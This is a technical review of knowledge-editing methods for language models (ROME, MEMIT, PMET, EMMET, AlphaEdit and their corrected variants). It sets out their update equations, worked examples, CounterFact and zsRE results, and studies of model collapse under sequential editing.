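# Knowledge-editing methods that followed ROME and MEMIT

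## How ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a model (2022)

Knowledge editing directly alters a small part of a trained language model's weights to change particular facts the model recalls. A language model learns facts as it learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For example, GPT-2 XL continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". A model's weights stay fixed after training, but office-holders, champions and company headquarters change. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and fine-tuning it on a few new statements tends to damage answers that should have stayed the same. An editing method should replace one association without changing the others.

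*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact in about two seconds on a single graphics processor. Its developers built it mainly to study where a model stores facts and did not intend it for large-scale use. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once. In one demonstration, the team used it to insert the results of the November 2022 US elections into the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Kevin Meng and Alex Andonian of MIT, David Bau of Northeastern University and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion worked on both methods, and Arnab Sen Sharma of Northeastern joined them for MEMIT. Later methods build on the equations of ROME and MEMIT. For example, EMMET extends ROME to many facts, and AlphaEdit restricts the update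 to protect existing knowledge.

### Keys, values and the choice of layer

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are transformers, which carry a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module (also called an MLP) processes each token's vector on its own. The feed-forward module has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and ROME and MEMIT edit the second matrix. Meng and colleagues treat that matrix as an associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The vector entering the matrix is a key that encodes a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the vector leaving it is a value that carries properties of that subject. An earlier view treated each neuron as its own key–value pair. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) point out in *KnowledgeDebugger* that under ROME's view the whole activation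 vector is the key, so a layer has infinitely many possible keys.

ROME and MEMIT choose the layers thought to recall a fact, then compute a change to those layers' weights, an approach later named "locate-then-edit". They locate the layers with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The clean run records every internal activation. The corrupted run adds random noise to the subject's tokens, so the model usually no longer gives the correct answer. The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores selected activations to their clean values. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer measures how much those activations matter.

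Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalls, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers at the subject's last token raised it by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. ROME therefore edits a single feed-forward layer near the centre of this effect, layer 18 of 48. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J in the same way and chose to edit layers 3 to 8.

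ROME then needs a key and a target value for the new fact. To get the key, it runs short texts through the model, each a random prefix followed by the subject, and averages the vectors that enter the matrix at the subject's last token. The averaging makes the edit hold in different contexts; without prefixes, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. To get the target value, it keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that would make the model predict the new answer. A second term in the search penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "{subject} is a", so that a model edited to place a tower in Paris still identifies it as a tower.

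### The two updates

The notation of Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, makes the two methods easy to compare. Let W₀ be the original matrix and Ŵ = W₀ + Δ the edited one. The new fact has key kₑ and target value vₑ. The columns of K₀ are preserved keys, sampled from ordinary text (100,000 of them, from Wikipedia, in ROME's case) to stand for knowledge that should not change, and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. ROME solves

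minimize ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² subject to Ŵkₑ = vₑ

The first part keeps the outputs for the preserved keys as close as possible to what they were, and the constraint forces the new fact in exactly. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔC₀ = Λkₑᵀ for some column vector Λ, and the constraint then fixes Λ. The result is

Δ = (vₑ − W₀kₑ) kₑᵀC₀⁻¹ / (kₑᵀC₀⁻¹kₑ)

The first factor is the residual, the target value minus what the weights currently output for the key. The factor C₀⁻¹ turns the change towards directions that are rare in keys from ordinary text, so that it disturbs other outputs less. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the edited weights output the target value for the key. When the denominator is very small, Δ becomes very large, which is how some single ROME edits wreck a model.

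MEMIT drops the exact constraint. It stacks the keys and target values of many facts into matrices Kₑ and Vₑ and weighs the two aims against each other:

minimize λ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² + ‖ŴKₑ − Vₑ‖²

Δ = (Vₑ − W₀Kₑ) Kₑᵀ (λC₀ + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹

The number λ controls how heavily MEMIT penalizes changes to old knowledge. When Meng and colleagues raised it, specificity and fluency improved, but fewer edits succeeded. They chose 15,000 for GPT-J, multiplying λ by the average of kkᵀ over the sampled keys rather than by the sum.

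A small example shows the difference. Let the matrix have one row, W₀ = [1, 0], and let the preserved keys be (2, 0) and (0, 1), so that C₀ = diag(4, 1). The new fact has key (1, 1) and target output 3. The current output is 1, so the residual is 2.

- ROME: kₑᵀC₀⁻¹ is (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25, so Δ = 2 × (0.25, 1) / 1.25 = (0.4, 1.6). The new output is 1 + 0.4 + 1.6 = 3, exactly as required. The outputs for the preserved keys move from 2 and 0 to 2.8 and 1.6, a squared disturbance ΔC₀Δᵀ of 3.2.
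- MEMIT with λ = 1: Δ = (0.22, 0.89). The new output is 2.11, short of the target, and the squared disturbance is only 0.99.

Both changes point in the same direction, and they lean towards the second coordinate because the preserved keys are smaller there. For a single fact, MEMIT's formula is ROME's with λ added to the denominator (2.25 here instead of 1.25), so MEMIT's answer approaches ROME's as λ approaches zero.

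MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. It first finds the hidden vector that the top layer of the range, L, should produce for each fact, then works upwards from the lowest layer. At layer l, it divides the remaining gap between the current and desired vectors by L − l + 1 and uses the result as the residual in the formula above. It recomputes the activations before moving up, because changing one layer alters the input to the next. With six layers, MEMIT tries to close a sixth of the gap at the first layer, a fifth of what is left at the second, and all of the remainder at the last.

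Gupta and colleagues stress that this spreading is separate from the least-squares formula, and that both ROME and MEMIT can run with or without it. When editing one fact at a time in a single layer of GPT-J, both methods scored 92.34 overall. Single-layer MEMIT handled batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, but only 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama-2-7B. With larger batches, spreading helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2.

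### CounterFact, zsRE and the standard scores

Two datasets recur in nearly every later paper. The older, zsRE, is a set of questions with true answers. One item pairs the question of what year the Panzer 58 entered service (1958) with a rephrased version and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because true statements can be too easy to insert, since a model may already assign them high probability. Each of its 21,919 records gives a false fact to insert. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It also includes two paraphrases, ten prompts about other institutions in Ankara, such as the broadcaster TRT Haber, and openings for the model to continue freely, such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating".

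The scores on CounterFact are as follows:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer (Glasgow) a higher probability than the old one (Ankara) on the edited prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on the paraphrases.
- Specificity, or locality, is the share of prompts about the neighbouring subjects on which the old answer, still correct for them, stays ahead of the new one.
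- Fluency is the entropy of two- and three-word sequences in generated text. It drops when the model repeats itself.
- The consistency score compares the vocabulary of generated text about the subject with Wikipedia articles on subjects that really have the new property, here institutions based in Glasgow. It does not test whether the model's statements agree with one another, and neither dataset asks multi-hop questions, which chain the edited fact with others.

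The first two scores are stricter on zsRE, where the new answer must be the model's top prediction. Under CounterFact's looser definition, a model with no preference between Glasgow and Ankara would score 50% on efficacy. An unedited model scores far lower because it favours the true answer.

ROME did well on single edits. On 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, it reached 100% efficacy, 96.4% generalization and 75.4% specificity, compared with 78.1% specificity for the unedited model. Plain fine-tuning matched ROME's efficacy, but specificity fell to 40.4%. Fifteen volunteers compared generated texts and found ROME's more consistent with the inserted fact but somewhat less fluent than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning. The entropy measure had not shown this difference in fluency. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answers to prompts about the Space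 Needle does not change its answers to prompts that start from Seattle.

With many facts the order of work matters. Batch editing computes one update for many facts together. Sequential editing applies edits, singly or in small batches, one after another to the same model. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J, with MEMIT in one batch and with ROME one at a time:

| | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Fluency | Consistency |
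|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| ROME, sequential | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |

ROME's three scores are all about 50%, as expected from a model that no longer distinguishes old answers from new. The usual overall score, the harmonic mean of the three, is 50.3 for this ruined model and 22.4 for the intact one, so it can mislead when read alone.

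The table also favors MEMIT by comparing its edits made in one batch with ROME's edits made in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested MEMIT in sequence too, editing GPT-J one fact at a time on a sample of 2,000 CounterFact facts. Specificity declined steadily, as it had under ROME, although ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits. MEMIT is the more robust method, but its result for one large batch is weak evidence of how it would perform on a model that someone updates every week.

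### The objection to causal tracing

ROME and MEMIT edit middle feed-forward layers because tracing found strong effects there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited each with ROME at a series of layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is strong. At layer 6, ROME's default in their setup, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. In other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance by at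 most 3.2 percentage points.

They attribute this to the way layers add information to a running total, which lets an edit in one layer override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows where information travels, which is not necessarily the best place to intervene. They do not dismiss tracing altogether, because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens.

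The original papers contain a partial answer. In the MEMIT experiments, edits to late layers with low average tracing effects were considerably worse than edits to the range chosen using tracing. So averages over many facts may help in choosing a range of layers even if traces of single facts do not. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. If so, one would not expect a fact's own trace to identify the best layer.

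But if that conjecture is right and an edit can work in many places, its success doesn't show where the model stored the fact before. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues on mechanistic grounds that rank-one edits should exist in any feed-forward layer between two components that pass the relevant information, whether or not the layer recalls the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case outside fact editing in which the best edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the full model. ROME's success is good evidence that its update works, but it only weakly supports the theory of storage behind the method.

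Later tests of tracing as a practical guide have given mixed, mostly unfavourable results. Benz and colleagues traced three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL and got layers 16, 12 and 20, but they tried only a handful of cases. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which covers models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, tracing matched the best layers closely in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98) but poorly in Dream (0.33). *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers with stronger tracing effects gave better edits in models that take speech as input, the opposite of Hase's finding.

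*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) offers the most useful alternative to choosing a layer by tracing. It tests edits at every layer, using a stabilized version of ROME. One fixed layer per model and dataset did nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. On the WikiBio dataset in GPT-2 XL, where the fixed layer did comparatively badly, it scored 0.83, against 0.89 for the per-fact choice and 0.69 for the layer that tracing selected. A layer found on one set of facts also worked on others, so a developer can search once per model. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to set MEMIT's layers, with recall peaking at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 in OLMo2-7B.

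## PMET, EMMET and the collapse of repeatedly edited models (2023–2024)

PMET (Precise Model Editing in a Transformer), from the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, changed both the target vector MEMIT computes for each fact and the rule it uses to divide the update among layers. EMMET kept MEMIT's targets but applied ROME's exact constraint to whole batches of facts. Both methods scored close to MEMIT on the standard metrics. Meanwhile, researchers found a more serious problem, which was that models could collapse after repeated edits. They traced part of this problem to a mistake in ROME's code.

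### PMET's targets and its larger steps

A transformer layer outputs the sum of the vector from the layer below, the attention module's output and the feed-forward module's output. MEMIT searches for a new value of this whole sum, then changes feed-forward weights to produce it. Li, Li and colleagues point out in *PMET* (2023) that this target contains information the feed-forward module does not need to supply. They first tried searching for a new feed-forward output alone, but the search sometimes stalled before the model gave the new answer. PMET therefore adjusts two vectors at once, one added to the attention output and one to the feed-forward output. After the search, it discards the attention vector and uses the adjusted feed-forward output as the target value in MEMIT's formula.

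To justify leaving the attention weights unchanged, Li and colleagues ran 1,209 factual statements through GPT-J and compared the last token's vector before and after each module. Beyond layer 15, the feed-forward vectors settled in a stable direction, while the attention vectors kept changing. They infer that attention stores general routines for extracting knowledge and few facts. A similarity measure is limited evidence for that conclusion, and their ablation is better evidence. When they also changed the attention weights, generalization on 10,000 facts rose by 0.7 percentage points and specificity fell by 2.8.

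Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, take the opposite view. Causal tracing in Qwen2.5-7B showed strong attention effects in roughly the first five layers, so their method, IntAttn-Edit, edits both attention and feed-forward modules in proportion to the traced effects. They report better results than methods that edit only feed-forward weights, especially when editing in batches. The two findings may be compatible, because IntAttn-Edit chooses its attention layers separately, whereas PMET's ablation changed attention in the layers already chosen for feed-forward edits.

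PMET's other change is in how it spreads the residual across layers. At layer l of a range ending at L, PMET divides the remaining gap by √(L − l + 1), while MEMIT divides it by L − l + 1. With six layers, the update at the lowest layer is meant to close 41% of the gap under PMET and 17% under MEMIT. If each layer closed exactly its intended share, the first two layers together would close 67% of the original gap under PMET and 33% under MEMIT.

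The results for 10,000 CounterFact edits, with three ablations, were as follows (in %; the last column is the harmonic mean of the other three):

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 | 86.2 |
| – with even spreading | 96.7 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 83.3 |
| – without the attention vector | 98.9 | 89.0 | 71.6 | 85.0 |
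| – also changing attention weights | 99.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 | 84.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-NeoX, PMET | 98.4 | 89.4 | 70.3 | 84.3 |

PMET looks best against MEMIT on GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, where generalization rose 7.2 points and specificity was almost unchanged, though fluency fell from 606.4 to 598.1. On GPT-J, PMET had higher generalization but lower specificity. On zsRE, the two methods scored about the same.

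In the even-spreading row, where PMET uses MEMIT's division rule, it lost 14.4 points of generalization and ended up well below MEMIT, while its specificity rose above MEMIT's. The weight changes were also much smaller. Most of PMET's advantage on paraphrases therefore comes from making a larger update, which also disturbs neighbouring facts more. Li and colleagues set λ to 6,000 on GPT-J, against MEMIT's 15,000, which also favours a larger update. The attention vector contributed less, and its effect varied with the number of facts edited. Removing it lowered generalization by 3.8 points at 10,000 facts, but at 1,000 facts generalization rose slightly without it and specificity fell by a point.

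PMET's first author, Xiaopeng Li, later concluded that dividing one residual among several layers was a mistake. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted each layer's share of MEMIT's residual directly into that layer's output and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. At the lowest layer, it rose by less than 0.1 in all three models they tried, while a residual computed afresh for that layer raised it by nearly 1. The small effect is partly by design, since under MEMIT no single layer has to produce the whole edit. But the shares also differed more in direction from the fresh residuals at lower layers, which is harder to justify by MEMIT's design.

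Their alternative, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the range and computes a separate residual for each. When Llama-3-8B was edited with 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100, BLUE raised MEMIT's efficacy from 65.7% to 99.6% and its specificity from 51.6% to 83.8%. The researchers copied the plain MEMIT figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the method, so some of the gap could reflect different set-ups. In a run of 3,000 edits, the model lost almost all of its ability on six general language tasks with plain MEMIT but kept it with BLUE.

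### EMMET and the exact batch update

Gupta and colleagues call the aim that ROME and MEMIT share the preservation-memorization objective. ROME pursues it with an exact constraint on one fact, and MEMIT with a penalty over many. EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing in a Transformer) supplies the missing combination, a constraint on many facts:

minimize ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² subject to ŴKₑ = Vₑ

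The derivation follows ROME's, with one vector of Lagrange multipliers per fact. Let those vectors be the columns of a matrix Λ. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

ΔC₀ = ΛKₑᵀ, so Δ = ΛKₑᵀC₀⁻¹

Putting this into the constraint (W₀ + Δ)Kₑ = Vₑ gives Λ(KₑᵀC₀⁻¹Kₑ) = Vₑ − W₀Kₑ. Solving for Λ and substituting back yields the update:

Δ = (Vₑ − W₀Kₑ) (KₑᵀC₀⁻¹Kₑ)⁻¹ KₑᵀC₀⁻¹

The matrix in the middle, D = KₑᵀC₀⁻¹Kₑ, has one row and one column per fact. For a single fact, D is the number in ROME's denominator, and the formula becomes ROME's.

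D can cause trouble when there are many facts, because it has an inverse only if the keys are linearly independent, and the inverse contains huge numbers when two keys are nearly parallel. In the earlier ROME example, W₀ = [1, 0], C₀ = diag(4, 1), and the output for the key (1, 1) must rise from 1 to 3. Suppose the batch also contains the key (1, 0.9), whose output should stay at 1. The only change that satisfies both constraints is Δ = (−18, 20), which raises the squared disturbance to the preserved keys from 3.2 to 1,696.

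Gupta and colleagues found that D was often this badly conditioned, so they add 0.1 to each entry on its diagonal. In the example, this shrinks Δ to about (0.02, 1.03) and the disturbance to 1.1. But the outputs are now 2.05 and 1.94 instead of 3 and 1, so the constraint no longer holds exactly.

With this correction, EMMET handled batches of up to 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, with scores almost identical to MEMIT's. When both methods edited only one layer, their scores changed in much the same way as the batches grew. On single edits, ROME and MEMIT tied in GPT-J and were close in GPT-2 XL (89.57 and 89.51 overall) and Llama-2-7B (91.69 and 90.86).

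Gupta and colleagues hoped that EMMET's exact constraint would do less damage to a model's other abilities. They edited Llama-2-7B with batches of 256 facts and tested it on four language tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. EMMET and MEMIT degraded it about equally. Gupta and colleagues suggest that exactness doesn't help because each key is only an average over several contexts, and that methods based on this objective may be near their limit.

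There is a simpler explanation for the resemblance. For any positive α,

(KₑᵀC₀⁻¹Kₑ + αI)⁻¹ KₑᵀC₀⁻¹ = Kₑᵀ(αC₀ + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹

and the right-hand side is the matching part of MEMIT's formula, with λ = α. Adding 0.1 to the diagonal therefore turns EMMET back into MEMIT with a particular λ. This also fits their finding that both methods reach the same best score, but EMMET only with a heavier weight on preservation: if C₀ carries a weight in EMMET, the equivalent λ is a tenth of it. Their comparison could thus hardly show whether a truly exact constraint would protect a model better.

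### Gradual forgetting and disabling edits

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tested ROME by inserting four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one fact at a time. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but specificity declined, the models slowly lost earlier edits, and their scores on four language tasks drifted down. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, the model abruptly lost almost all earlier edits, could no longer perform the language tasks, and could not be edited further. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli call the slow decline gradual forgetting and the sudden failure catastrophic forgetting.

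The edited layer's distance from its original weights followed the same pattern, growing slowly and then jumping suddenly. A single edit could cause the jump without accumulated damage. Each fact at which a model had failed also broke a fresh model when inserted as its very first edit. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Accumulated changes can still explain the slow decline that came before the sudden failure.

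With MEMIT, by contrast, collapse depended on earlier edits. When MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, catastrophic forgetting began after about 1,400 edits, and the edit that triggered it did no such harm when applied to the unedited model. GPT-J kept its language-task scores for most of the run, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before its sudden failure.

### Two keys in one formula

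Nothing in ROME's published equation explained the disabling edits. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the cause in the code. The equation uses only the key averaged over random prefixes. The code used that averaged key k̄ in some places and the key from the plain prompt, k°, in others:

Δ = (vₑ − W₀k°) k̄ᵀC₀⁻¹ / (k̄ᵀC₀⁻¹k°)

The denominator is always positive when the same key is on both sides of C₀⁻¹, because that matrix is positive definite. It can come close to zero when the two keys differ, which explains the enormous updates.

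The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. After 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits on GPT-J, the original code had 62.4% efficacy, 59.1% generalization and 52.1% specificity, for an overall score of 57.5. r-ROME had 97.9%, 96.2% and 59.5%, for an overall score of 80.2. p-ROME, a variant that uses the plain key throughout, also avoided sudden collapse and scored 75.6, so using one key consistently mattered more than which key it was.

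The correction removed the sudden failures but not the gradual ones. When r-ROME made the same 5,000 edits separately, each in a fresh model, specificity was 80.6%, about 21 points higher than when it made them one after another in a single model. "Rebuilding ROME", the paper that introduced r-ROME, acknowledges that general abilities still decline and that the updates keep growing. AlphaEdit and other later methods address this growth.

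Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same inconsistency and asked why it ruined only some edits. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal facts and 0.04 for facts that caused collapse. Nearly all the facts that caused collapse in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had one-word subjects at the start of the prompt. In models that process text from left to right, the first token has no preceding context, and its internal vector differs from those of later tokens. Adding a prefix moves the subject out of first position, so the averaged and plain keys for these facts differ sharply.

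Tests on other models supported this explanation. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did not collapse after the same edits because their tokenizers place a special marker before the text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Llama-2-7B also had its own 21 collapse cases among CounterFact's 21,919 records. The subjects in these cases end in a full stop, and the collapses remain unexplained.

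Their corrected version, C-ROME, makes the same change as r-ROME. It kept the worst perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) at 70.7 in GPT-2 XL on the collapse cases, compared with 68.8 before editing and more than 26,000 under the original code. But many of these edits no longer took effect. C-ROME attaches the new fact to the key for a subject with text before it, while the test prompt still begins with the subject. Putting one of the random prefixes from the editing stage in front of the test prompt restored efficacy:

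| C-ROME on collapse cases | Efficacy (%) | With prefix | Generalization (%) | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2 | 100 | 14.3 | 16.9 |
| GPT-J | 30.6 | 100 | 30.8 | 32.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.7 | 91.3 | 12.7 | 29.4 |

The prefix helped much less with paraphrases. It is also awkward in practice, because whoever runs the edited model would have to add text before any prompt that begins with such a subject. The problem affects few facts, so it barely changes average scores.

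### Sequential tests in 2026

A small replication from August 2026 again found ROME more fragile than MEMIT. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME. By 25 sequential edits, retention of earlier edits and specificity had both fallen to zero. MEMIT, which Singh tested only on GPT-J, kept both at 100% through the recorded checkpoints. Singh attributes this to MEMIT's design for mass editing, but a disabling edit could also explain why ROME failed so early.

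The test is too small to support a firm conclusion. It is a side experiment by one independent researcher, Singh, who does not state how many checkpoints the MEMIT run had. In Singh's separate test on 2,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, MEMIT reached only 45.8% efficacy, with 97.2% specificity. These figures suggest that Singh's MEMIT set-up makes unusually weak updates, which would leave a model intact for longer.

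ROME does not always fail this soon. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), ROME's edits to a diffusion language model remained about 99% reliable after 100 sequential edits, although generalization and specificity fell during the first ten. These models usually let each token attend to later tokens, which should make the first token less unusual. This may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test it.

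MEMIT can damage a model even when the model retains every edit. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports 1,000 sequential MEMIT edits on two models. Mistral fell to 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, while Qwen still scored 61%. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and specificity looked normal. The experiments used fewer samples to estimate C₀ than MEMIT's published setting, which may have made the damage worse. Over longer sequences, the edits themselves disappear. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), ROME and MEMIT both scored zero on CounterFact after 4,000 sequential edits to Llama-2-13B.

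## AlphaEdit and long sequences of edits (2024–2026)

Even with ROME's code corrected, models still got worse over long sequences of edits. To limit the damage, two methods from 2024 adjust each update after an existing editor has computed it. RECT sets the smallest entries of the weight change to zero. PRUNE limits the edited matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, because a matrix with a high ratio can amplify small disturbances. AlphaEdit, from the University of Science and Technology of China and the National University of Singapore, changes the update formula itself, so that edits avoid the directions that the model's activations take on ordinary text.

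### Projecting the update

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) object in *AlphaEdit* that MEMIT's penalty forces a trade-off between protecting old knowledge and making new edits succeed. They instead allow only changes that do not affect the outputs for the preserved keys. A change Δ meets this condition if ΔK₀ = 0, which means that Δ lies in the null space of K₀.

AlphaEdit works with the much smaller matrix C₀, which has the same null space. It decomposes C₀ into eigenvectors (the columns of U) and eigenvalues (on the diagonal of Λ):

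C₀ = UΛUᵀ

Each eigenvalue measures how far the preserved keys extend along its eigenvector. AlphaEdit discards the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.01, collects the others in a matrix Û and forms the projection

P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying any matrix M by P removes the parts of M that act on the discarded directions. If the remaining eigenvalues were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero too, and (W + MP)K₀ would equal WK₀ for every M. AlphaEdit therefore drops the penalty on K₀ and solves

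minimize ‖(W + MP)Kₑ − Vₑ‖² + ‖MP‖² + ‖MPKₚ‖²

Here W is the current matrix, including any earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts and the second keeps the change small. The last is the history term: Kₚ holds the keys of facts edited earlier, and the term penalizes changes to their outputs. Writing R for the residual Vₑ − WKₑ and setting the derivative to zero gives

(MPKₑ − R)KₑᵀP + MP + MPKₚKₚᵀP = 0

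Solving for the change Δ = MP gives the update:

Δ = RKₑᵀP (KₑKₑᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + I)⁻¹

P depends only on the original model, so a developer computes it once.

With W₀ = [1, 0] again, suppose the output for the key (1, 1) should rise from 1 to 3. If C₀ = diag(4, 0), the preserved keys have no component along the second coordinate, so P = diag(0, 1). AlphaEdit's change, Δ = (0, 1), raises the output to 2, which is short of the target because of the ‖MP‖² term. The disturbance ΔC₀Δᵀ is 0.

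Now suppose the second eigenvalue is 0.005. It is below the cutoff, so AlphaEdit makes the same change, but the change now causes a disturbance of 0.005. The guarantee is therefore only approximate, and the error accumulates. Ten such changes in the same direction would raise the disturbance to 0.5, because it grows with the square of the total change. MEMIT would multiply the small eigenvalue by λ instead of ignoring it, and with λ = 1,000 it would raise the output only to 1.33. AlphaEdit makes stronger edits because it ignores the disturbance they cause in rarely used directions.

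A second edit shows what the history term does. Suppose the key (0, 1), whose output is now 1, has the target −1. Without the history term, the change is (0, −1), which returns the first fact's output from 2 to 1 and completely undoes the first edit. With the term, the change is (0, −0.67), which preserves a third of the first edit but moves the second fact's output less far towards its target.

### Results after 2,000 edits

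Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100 (all scores in %):

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| – MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| – PRUNE | 68.3 | 64.8 | 49.8 |
| – RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| – AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| – MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
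| – PRUNE | 86.2 | 86.9 | 53.9 |
| – RECT | 98.8 | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| – AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

The gain depends heavily on the model. AlphaEdit succeeded on LLaMA3, where MEMIT had largely failed, but on GPT-J MEMIT's edits already worked and AlphaEdit mainly improved specificity, by 12 points. Fang and colleagues used their own implementation of PRUNE to get its figures because the method's code was not public.

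AlphaEdit also kept LLaMA3's scores on six language tasks at their original level through 3,000 edits, while the other methods' scores approached zero after 2,000. But its specificity on LLaMA3 fell by almost 22 points. The projection protects directions that are common in the sampled text, and the keys of neighbouring subjects may have components in directions it doesn't protect.

### The 2026 reproduction

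Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the official code on the original paper's three models and got nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity. On LLaMA3, efficacy was 99.3% and specificity was 69.0%.

They could not reproduce the quality of the generated text. Their consistency score on LLaMA3 was 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original paper. Part of the problem was a text-generation function that mishandled prompts of different lengths. Replacing it brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. Either another fault remains in the code or the edits damage text generation in a way that the efficacy and specificity scores do not detect.

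AlphaEdit's efficacy on newer models varied, reaching 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B and 97.5% on Llama-3.2-3B but only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's merged weight matrices interfere with the step that locates the subject. However, Phi-3 scored 46.4% before editing, compared with 11–16% for the other newer models, so the test may not have measured its knowledge properly. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward module, which could distort the change that AlphaEdit computes. This rescaling would affect MEMIT too, so the projection is not clearly the cause of the failure.

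Suresh and Hariharan also continued to 10,000 edits. Efficacy on CounterFact (in %) was as follows:

| Edits | LLaMA3-8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 48.5 | 47.5 |

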